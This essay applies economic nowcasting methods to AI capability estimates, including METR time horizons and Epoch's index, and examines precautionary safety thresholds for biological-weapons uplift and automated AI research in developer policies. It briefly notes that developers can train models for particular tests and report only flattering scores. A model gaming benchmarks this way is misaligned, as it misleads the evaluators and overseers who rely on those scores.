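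Giannone and colleagues found that how much a data release improves a nowcast depends heavily on its timing. The biggest improvement came from a group of releases that includes the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey of manufacturers, because it was the first to describe the current month. Industrial production measures output directly, but it added nothing because it came out after other data that indicated the same thing.

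In the first month of a quarter, the nowcast was less accurate than assuming constant growth. It became more accurate after the employment report at the start of the second month. For later quarters, neither the model nor a survey of professional forecasters beat the constant-growth assumption, so the model's advantage was limited to the current quarter.

### How accurate economic nowcasts are

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta adapts these techniques in its nowcast of GDP. According to its *GDPNow* page, the model estimates 13 components of GDP separately and combines them, and is updated six or seven times a month. Staff don't adjust the result by judgement or change the code mid-quarter.

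On March 2, 2026, GDPNow estimated first-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.0%. investingLive (2026) reported that the estimate was down to 2.1% four days later, after new data lowered the estimates for consumer spending and investment. By April 9, the growth estimate had fallen to 1.3%, with the first official figure due on April 30.

From 2011 to mid-2025, the final nowcast before each official release missed the first official figure by an average of 0.77 percentage points. The root-mean-squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was 1.17 points. These errors are large for an economy that usually grows by 2% or 3% a year. The Atlanta Fed sees no compelling evidence that its model is more accurate than professional forecasters.

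Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what the New York Fed's current model would have estimated since 2006, using only the data available at each date. The table shows their results converted to root-mean-squared errors in percentage points.

| Time before first official figure | 2006–2019, against first official figure | 2006–2019, against third official figure | Late 2020 to early 2023, against first official figure |
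|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| One month | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| One day | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Before the pandemic, errors shrank as data came in. Afterwards they were roughly twice as large, and the last month of data didn't reduce them. The table leaves out the two most extreme quarters of 2020. In the first of these, the reconstructed nowcast fell to an impossible −143% in May and ended between −36% and −37%. Its final 68% range was 2.8 points wide and did not include the first official figure, −32.9%.

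Nowcasts are most useful in unusual periods. Siliverstovs (2021) tested the New York Fed's model and found that it did no better than the historical average in expansions but reduced squared errors by about 90% in recessions. Similarly, extending the trend in AI capability may work as well as a more elaborate estimate while growth is steady, but it can't show that growth has just changed, as it did when reasoning models arrived in 2024.

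### Vintages

Official figures also change. For the third quarter of 2022, the government first reported growth of 2.6% and later revised it to 3.2%. Economists call each dated version of an estimate a vintage. Anyone who tests a nowcast needs the vintages that were available at the time, since later data would give the model information that nobody had yet. Giannone and colleagues had no complete set of old vintages, so they reproduced the timing of past releases but used revised figures.

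METR's time horizons have vintages too, because METR can revise the figure for a model that hasn't changed. Its first figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. This rose by 11%, to about 5 hours 20 minutes, when METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the figure fell to 4 hours 53 minutes.

The January revision changed the estimates for other models more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 30 minutes, and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In the January estimates, Opus 4.5's horizon was about 1.5 times GPT-5's. Comparing the January figure for Opus 4.5 with the older figure for GPT-5 would have given a ratio of 2.3, and much of that apparent progress would have come from the revision. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131,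 mostly because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose.

### Why measurements of AI arrive late

METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but software failures and manual checks stretch the whole process to at least one to two weeks. METR also can't test every model, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon.

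If horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-week delay makes a measurement of the best models about 9% too low, which is negligible compared with METR's margins of error. A nine-month delay makes it too low by a factor of five to six.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated evaluators tracking a growing capability and found that limited budgets can make them substantially late in detecting it. Using METR's logistic curve reduced the lag, presumably because it draws on results from tasks of every length and so needs fewer of the expensive long ones.

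Outsiders know even less about unreleased models, such as the "Model 2" in Anthropic's August risk report. If a developer's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, its horizon would be about 1.8 times as long at the same doubling time. That figure depends entirely on the assumed lead and doubling time, and outsiders usually have no test results to correct it.

### A common scale for different benchmarks

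Other benchmark scores are the AI equivalent of early economic indicators, and developers often publish some on the day of release. But models take different tests, and 60% on a hard test may reflect more ability than 90% on an easy one. A capability index puts these scores on one scale. The best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses a method from educational testing called item response theory:

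expected score = σ(αᵦ × (C − Dᵦ))

C is the model's capability, Dᵦ is the difficulty of benchmark b, and αᵦ is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that together best fit all the known scores.

Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks. On the first, model A scores 88%, which puts it two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and model B scores 27%, one unit below. A is therefore three units ahead of B. If model C is one unit ahead of A on the second benchmark, it is four units ahead of B, even though B and C have no benchmark in common.

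Epoch AI sets its scale so that GPT-5 scores 150. It estimates that o1-mini, from September 2024, scores about 137, with a 90% interval of 133 to 138. Epoch AI reports that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

The scale has no natural zero, so a model at 150 isn't 50% more capable than one at 100. The size of a point also depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Benchmark designers write new tests to separate the latest models, so a change in the tests can be mistaken for a change in capability. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. This may have exaggerated the speed-up that year.

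### Old models in new studies

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the index to measure how far published research trails the best models. They searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested named language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They used a language model to extract the details. For each paper with enough information, they compared the strongest model tested with the best public model at the time of the test.

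The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That is about nine months of progress at 14 points a year, but would be 21 months at the 6 points a year of models without reasoning training. The gap also widened by about 4 points a year. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap at the date of the test, so readers have to add the time it took to publish the paper.

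The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18% of the papers with available full text gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months at the recent rate. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful to choose recent models, so the typical gap may lie between the two figures.

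An old result does harm only if readers don't know what it describes. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Many readers will take the observed results in such papers as estimates of present capability. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions a newer model would overturn.

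### Predicting a time horizon from other scores

Because METR's horizon measurements take time, people have tried to predict them from an index. They fit a line relating the index to the logarithm of the horizon, using models for which both are known, and then estimate a new model's horizon from its index value.

In February 2026, a blogger did this for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. He added four recent benchmarks to Epoch AI's index and fitted the line to eight models from 2025. His data were also incomplete, with four scores for Opus, three for Codex, and only one benchmark in common.

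The line's estimate for Codex was close to the average guess of the blogger's social media followers, but its estimate for Opus was far above their average, largely because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The blogger suspected that Anthropic had published only its more flattering results, so he guessed a much lower figure for Opus. METR published its first measurements of both models on February 20.

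| Model | Followers' average guess | Blogger's guess | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | 12 hours (corrected in March) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours | About 6.5 hours (first published figure) |

The Codex figure comes from the news site Aigazine, and METR's March correction may have lowered it. The blogger's guess was too low by a factor of 1.4 for Opus and too high by a factor of 1.3 for Codex. He expected the two models to be almost equal, but METR's figure for Opus was nearly double its figure for Codex.

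When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, the blogger repeated the analysis. The new scores made the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark look easier and SWE-Bench Pro look harder. As a result, Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither had any new scores. METR's measurements put Opus ahead of Codex.

It is hard to say how wrong the guess for Opus was. METR (2026) found that its estimate of the model's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when publicly available tasks are excluded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The blogger's guess of 8.7 hours falls between these two figures and well inside METR's very wide 95% interval.

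Epoch AI has made similar predictions with its own index. It predicted a horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Aigazine, but METR's first published figure was 1.9 times as long. Yet the index explained 92% of the variation in METR's results (R² = 0.92). A high R² is easier to get when the models range from very weak to very strong, and it doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction for the newest model.

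These three predictions missed by factors of 1.3 to 1.9. Naam used the same kind of conversion, so his ratios may be off by similar amounts, or by more for models stronger than any that METR had measured.

### Combining a trend with benchmark scores

A forecaster with both a trend and some benchmark scores can combine them. Suppose a new model's estimated horizon is 16 hours based on the trend in METR's chart and 32 hours based on an index. Horizons grow by multiplication, so base-2 logarithms are easier to use, with 16 hours as 4 and 32 hours as 5. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 1 for the trend, a typical error of a factor of 2, and 0.5 for the index, a factor of about 1.4. This index error is slightly smaller than that of the index predictions above.

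If the errors are independent, each estimate gets a weight of one divided by its squared standard deviation. This gives the trend a weight of 1 and the index a weight of 4:

combined estimate = (1 × 4 + 4 × 5) ÷ (1 + 4) = 4.8

The combined standard deviation is 1 ÷ √5, or about 0.45. Converted back to hours, the estimate is 2^4.8, or about 28, with a 95% range of 15 to 51.

But the errors probably aren't independent, because both estimates depend on METR's earlier horizons. METR thinks most of its longest task times are probably too high, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One rough correction would lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. Such an error would raise both the trend and the index prediction.

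If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the covariance is c = ρ × 1 × 0.5, and the best weight for the trend is:

weight of trend = (0.5² − c) ÷ (1² + 0.5² − 2c)

The index gets the rest.

| Correlation of errors | Weight of trend | Weight of index | Combined estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 28 hours | 15–51 hours |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 29 hours | 15–57 hours |
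| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 32 hours | 16–63 hours |
| 0.8 | −33% | 133% | 40 hours | 22–74 hours |

At a correlation of 0.5, the trend adds nothing because it behaves like a noisier copy of the index prediction, with the same error plus some of its own. Giannone and colleagues describe an extreme case in economics, in which two sets of data move together exactly and only the one released first improves the nowcast.

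At a correlation of 0.8, the best estimate is higher than both original estimates. The errors mostly go in the same direction, and the trend's error is usually larger. Since the trend came out lower than the index, both are probably too low. The arithmetic is right, but nobody knows the correlation well enough to rely on a negative weight for the trend. A cautious forecaster would do better to use the index alone and keep its wider range.

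If the forecaster wrongly assumes that the two sources' errors are independent, the range changes as well as the estimate. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the forecaster still uses weights of 20% and 80%, the real standard deviation is 0.53. The 95% range around 28 hours should be 14 to 57 hours instead of 15 to 51. The difference is small with two sources, but it grows as the forecaster adds more benchmarks that share errors.

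### What GDP has that capability lacks

The Atlanta Fed's *What Is GDPNow?* defines GDP as the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period. Economists argue about what GDP leaves out, and the government revises the figures, but everyone who nowcasts GDP is estimating the same official number and can soon compare their estimates with it. GDPNow's average error is calculated from 56 such comparisons.

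AI capability has no agreed definition. METR (2026) puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, although the model can do much longer software tasks. An overall capability score requires weighting each kind of task, and there is no single correct weighting.

No official figure for AI capability arrives later, either. METR's measurements are the closest substitute, but METR doesn't measure every model, and its figure for Opus 4.6 changes by 40% depending on the choice of tasks. The early data are also worse, because AI developers choose which scores to announce and can train their models to do well on particular tests, while statistical agencies publish on a fixed calendar whether or not the news is good.

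Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by predicting a specific measurement, such as the first 50% horizon that METR will publish for a named model on its current tasks. They can then check the prediction against METR's figure. If METR's task times are too long, both numbers will be too high, so that shared error won't affect the comparison. But the result describes only METR's tasks. A safety report may need to estimate how much a model helps novices with dangerous biology, and nobody regularly publishes a figure for that. To check a nowcast of it, evaluators would have to run a trial on at least some of the models afterwards.

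## Safety thresholds that respond to suspected or expected capability

Developers rarely have a trial result for the dangerous use they worry about but still have to choose safeguards, so their policies let them act on a suspicion, a warning sign or a forecast. When a developer puts stronger safeguards on a model, readers easily conclude that it has a dangerous capability, even if the developer thought this unlikely.

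### Four triggers

Suppose D is a dangerous capability, such as giving novices useful help with a known biological weapon at a stated success rate. A developer might add safeguards against D for any of four reasons.

| Trigger | When it fires | What a reader may infer about the model today |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Evaluators saw the model do D, or a harmless task that is just as hard | It has D, at least under the test conditions |
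| Not ruled out | Evaluators could not establish that the model lacks D | The chance that it has D is not negligible, but may be small |
| Early warning | The model passed a chosen test that is easier than D | It has some of the abilities that D requires, and may lack the rest |
| Expected by a date | The developer's probability that some model will have D by a stated date is above a chosen level | Nothing directly, since today's model may clearly lack D |

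Whether evaluators can rule out D depends on their tests as well as on the model. Suppose D means succeeding in at least 20% of attempts. If a model fails all of 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (one-sided 95% limit), so the evaluators can't rule out D. If the same model fails all of 100 attempts, the limit falls to 3%, so they can rule it out. A developer with poor tests could therefore truthfully write "we cannot rule out D" about almost any model.

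An early-warning test should be so easy that nearly every model with D passes it, so many models without D will pass too. Say one new model in ten has D, and the test passes 95% of the models that have it and 40% of those that don't. A model that passes then has a 21% chance of having D, and one that fails has a 1% chance. The test is therefore much better at ruling out D than at confirming it, and it stops being useful once every new model passes.

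According to the changelog in its policy, Anthropic turned its threshold for a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own into a "checkpoint" in October 2024. Reaching the checkpoint leads to closer evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards but doesn't require the safeguards. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance as automatic triggers, because they could miss new risks or be too cautious.

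An expected capability may belong to a model that nobody has trained yet. For example, an evaluator can forecast a 30% chance that some model will have a particular capability by next summer while being certain that no model has it today.

### The wording of four policies

The table compares four texts: Anthropic's policy (July 2026 version), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version), and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025).

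| Text | Operative words | Closest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "ability to significantly help" | Shown |
| Anthropic, sabotage by misaligned models | "plausible these AI systems could" | Not ruled out |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical threats | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Shown |
| Google DeepMind, all its critical capability levels | "alert threshold" | Early warning |
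| EU code, tiers of risk not yet reached | "reasonably foresee" | Expected by a date |

Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026, and the current text uses different standards of evidence for different risks. The weapons threshold applies when a model has the relevant ability, while the sabotage threshold applies if a model could plausibly carry out sabotage. For AI research, Anthropic would act if it expected the pace of progress to double, even before that happened. Anthropic adds that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds for AI research may be sensible, with less demanding safeguards attached, but it has not set any.

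OpenAI's framework also defines its biology threshold as the ability to help novices create known threats. In practice, OpenAI has acted without confirming that a system has such an ability. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as "High" in biology while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice in this way. Similarly, it said in 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

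Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below its critical levels, so that a model triggers an alert if it might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. An alert is therefore partly a forecast. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered an alert for cybersecurity, although Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level.

The EU code requires companies that sign it to define tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not reached. Where possible, they must also estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and explain their assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Of the four texts, the code comes closest to requiring a proper forecast. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as Stelling and colleagues explain, so this wording carries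 more legal weight in Europe than a company's own policy.

### When precaution pays

A developer's belief is the probability, p, that a model has D. Its decision also depends on costs. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit, an unguarded model with D causes an expected loss of 20, and safeguards prevent the whole loss. Without safeguards, the expected loss is 20p. Safeguards are worth their cost if 20p is more than 1, which means that p is above 5%. If they prevent only a fraction of the loss, the general rule is:

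break-even probability = cost of safeguards ÷ (fraction of loss prevented × loss)

With safeguards that prevent half the loss, the break-even probability rises to 10%.

If the break-even point is 5%, a developer will add the safeguards whether it puts the chance of D at 6% or 95%. Suppose a developer assesses 100 models and accurately gives 50 of them a 1% chance of having D, 30 a 10% chance and 20 a 40% chance. It protects the last two groups. On average, 11 of those 50 protected models (22%) have D, compared with 11.5% of all 100. The decision to add safeguards is therefore some evidence that a model has D, but it doesn't show that the model probably has D, since 78% of the protected models lack it.

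Developers also have reason to keep safeguards after their suspicion has faded, because the cost of building them has already been spent. If building the safeguards accounts for 80% of the total cost and running them for 20%, and they are worth building only when the probability of the capability is above 5%, then they are worth keeping when it is above 1%. A developer whose estimate falls from 10% to 3% should keep them, although it would not have built them at 3%.

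The 5% figure depends on the assumed costs. If the loss were 10,000 times the cost of the safeguards, the break-even probability would be 0.01%, and a developer could justify protecting almost any model. Companies don't publish such ratios. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on how well they define the amount of risk the company will accept, and none scored as high as 25%. Outsiders therefore can't infer from a company's safeguards the probability that led the company to adopt them.

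A developer may also loosen a safeguard because it blocks too many legitimate requests, even if its estimate of the model's capability hasn't changed. Legitimate biologists and attackers often ask for similar things, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut those blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The change did not mean that Fable 5 had turned out to be less capable.

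### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under "ASL-3", its stronger standard of safeguards and security. Anthropic had not established that the model needed this standard. The relevant threshold was an earlier version of the known-weapons threshold that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

The decision began with the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had judged that model to be far enough below the threshold that ordinary safeguards were sufficient. But the model had improved somewhat on test tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. Based on that expectation, Anthropic began preparing stronger safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company started then so that it could have the safeguards ready before they might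 be needed and begin refining them.

Opus 4 then scored clearly higher than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. After that, Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the stronger standard. It explained that determining whether a model has passed a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved more modestly, did not approach the threshold.

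It is less clear whether Anthropic had a choice. *Activating ASL3 protections* says that the company's policy required the higher standard for any model that had reached the threshold, and for any model that Anthropic had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. On that wording, failing to rule out the capability was enough to make the safeguards compulsory. But the same announcement calls the decision proactive and cites a provision that let Anthropic use a higher standard than it was sure it needed.

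Anthropic said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. In its July 2026 policy, it instead promises to "maintain or improve" them for models with the known-weapons capability. The calculation above would lead us to expect this once a company has paid to build its safeguards.

### The biology classifications of 2026

Anthropic's system cards now call the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and the one for novel weapons CB-2. For CB-1, the cards mostly report decisions. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, used the same verb for Claude Opus 5 in July, and treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way in September. These decisions imply that Anthropic thought CB-1 safeguards were justified for all three models, but not that it had seen any of them give a novice dangerous help. According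 to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with modest training could misuse Mythos 5.

The cards report judgements that a model falls short of the CB-2 threshold. The June card called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

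That last statement is hard to interpret because Anthropic had just changed the definition of CB-2. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) described a model that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since late May, the definition has required a model that can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. That raised the capability required, but the damage required fell from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse.

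Mythos 5 seems to meet the April standard for the amount of help, but whether it would have met the whole standard also depends on how much damage the weapons could do, which the June statement doesn't specify. "Below CB-2" therefore meant different things in April and June, and readers need to check the definitions before treating two such results as a trend.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentator's review of the system card, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on demanding scientific projects. One project concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. Some of the results point towards greater capability:

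- Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.

Other results suggest weaker capability. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing only loosely relevant research and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

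MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September model, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on weaknesses in the model's judgement observed in tests run by people. Judgement is much of what a rare specialist contributes, so it makes sense to look for such weaknesses. But these tests are small and slow, and their results depend on how well the participants use the model. Teams testing Mythos 5.2 reported significant practical problems with products and tools that were not necessarily caused by the model, so the same model might have done better with better tools.

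Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but wants to know what result would have led to the opposite decision. He also doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump in capability. His first complaint seems right. If feasibility scores of 3 out of 10 are too low, readers can't tell whether 5 would be enough, and Anthropic can't show that it would have decided differently if the results had been worse.

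### The trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. Of these, 77 could use the internet and then-current language models, and 76 could use only the internet.

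Four people with the models completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five people with only the internet (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could not detect a moderate effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet alone to 7 points in favour of the models, so the data are compatible with the models doubling the completion rate.

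Other results suggest the models may have helped a little. The group with the models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory. It bears most directly on models of Opus 4's generation, but even for those it doesn't necessarily show that Anthropic was wrong to add safeguards. Suppose Anthropic had estimated a 20% chance that Opus 4 was over the threshold, and that a trial like this one would find no significant effect 40% of the time if the capability existed and 95% of the time if it didn't. The result should then lower the probability to 0.08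 ÷ (0.08 + 0.76), or about 10%, which is half the original estimate but still above the 5% break-even point.

The trial can't settle the classifications of autumn 2026, because nobody in it used the models being classified. If capability on Epoch AI's index kept rising by 14 points a year, the best models of autumn 2026 were about 17 points ahead of those in the trial, roughly twice the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Applying the trial's result to Opus 5.5 assumes that this progress adds little in the laboratory. That may be true, because pipetting and keeping cells alive depend on practice that a chatbot can't supply, but it is a projection that the trial did not test. The trial is even less relevant to CB-2, because it studied novices and the CB-2 threshold concerns well-funded teams of trained scientists.

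### Blurred records and slow proof

One objection to precautionary classifications is that they make the public record hard to interpret. Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional", but a commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was still confused about the difference between a model that has reached a level and one that the company treats as if it had. News reports can omit the distinction. Anthropic's June card treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* reported that Anthropic had concluded the model met the CB-1 threshold. A historian relying on such reports might date the arrival of dangerous biology assistance a year or more too early.

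Defenders can reply that Anthropic did state its uncertainty, and that readers left it out. They can also argue that a record of only proven capabilities would mislead in the other direction, because it would group a model of unknown status with clearly harmless ones. gentic.news similarly sees a built-in bias towards "not crossed" in CB-2, and suggests intermediate warning levels. These would help only if developers chose tests that current models still fail.

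Both replies are sound, but they don't cover cases where the developer never settles a provisional classification. If Anthropic treats every new model as CB-1 and never publishes a later finding, readers will eventually learn nothing from the label about how models differ.

Linking safeguards closely to findings can also make the record of those findings less reliable. GovAI reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because declaring a higher threshold crossed would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Letting a developer add safeguards without such a declaration weakens that incentive, but also lets the developer postpone the declaration indefinitely.

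The objection to waiting for proof is that it comes too late. The novice trial began soon after Opus 4's release, but its results appeared about nine months after the release, when Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that waited for the results would have left Opus 4 without the stronger safeguards for most of the time it was one of the company's best models, and the results would have covered an older generation of models.

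Critics of precaution can object that this argument could justify restrictions indefinitely, since the next model will always be newer than the latest trial. The burden can be considerable. For about two months, Fable 5's early restrictions kept most people from using Anthropic's best public model to answer ordinary biology questions. A developer can avoid both blocking a whole field and waiting for proof by starting with broad safeguards while it knows little and narrowing them as evidence comes in, as Anthropic did in August. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes another way to reduce the burden, which is to let biomedical organisations apply for access to the version with fewer restrictions.

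## How fast AI research was moving at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's thresholds for weapons concern what a model can help people do, while its threshold for automated AI research can depend on how fast the company's models are improving and why. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and outside observers gave different answers about whether the company had crossed the research threshold. They were partly making different kinds of claims, about how fast progress had been, what had caused it and what would happen next.

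### "Observe or expect"

The policy that Anthropic put into force on July 8, 2026 gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which happens if:

- Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" double the rate of progress in the overall capabilities of AI;
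- it is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity; and
- progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year, a developer uses 3 times as much computing power for training and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together is worth a 9-fold increase in compute. At double the rate, the developer would gain a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

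The policy compares the new rate with two others: the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research, and the rate that Anthropic would expect today if AI contributed little. The July wording is harder to satisfy than the April wording, which required only a comparison with the rate expected without AI's help and a trend that "could" lead to more acceleration.

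The word "expect" also makes the threshold easier to meet. A company can observe a rate only after it has built and tested several models, which may take most of a year. Anthropic can declare the threshold met earlier if it has good reason to think that its next few models will arrive at double the old rate. But the policy gives no probability or deadline. "Expect" could mean that a doubling is more likely than not or nearly certain, and it could refer to next month's models or next year's, so two people who agree on every number could still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

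If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, Anthropic must give an almost complete version to an outside reviewer, who publishes a commentary. Anthropic has also promised that if it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

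### From "not yet" to "may imminently"

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in the spring, in its review of the February 2026 risk report. It objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. Anthropic had also relied on a small staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

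Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, describing the situation as of July 15. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic judged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

METR saw a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than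 two". That seems right, because nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%, and a reader of the public sentence would have assumed the estimate was much further below two.

On November 2, Anthropic amended the document for its planned share offering to state that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI significantly accelerating research and development. Anthropic based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. The company was still evaluating the data and had not concluded that any current model was past the threshold.

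The word "expect" makes this statement awkward. If Anthropic were confident that its rate of progress was about to double, it would already expect a doubled rate, which on a plain reading would meet that part of the threshold. The word "may" avoids the problem because a company can think something possible without expecting it. Readers can't tell how likely Anthropic thought it was, since the sentence gives neither a probability nor a date. Share-offering documents also have a different purpose from risk reports, because companies use them to warn investors about things that might happen. This warning also served as an advertisement for Anthropic's technology.

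METR published two documents three days later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". This doesn't contradict Anthropic's August estimate, because the true figure could plausibly be above two if the best guess is slightly below two and the uncertainty is large. The other document covered the months up to October.

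### Eleven weeks inside the company

For the second document, METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

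This was far more access than outside evaluators usually get. A passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* shows that METR even saw Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would score. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR depended on the company for its data and had limited means of checking it.

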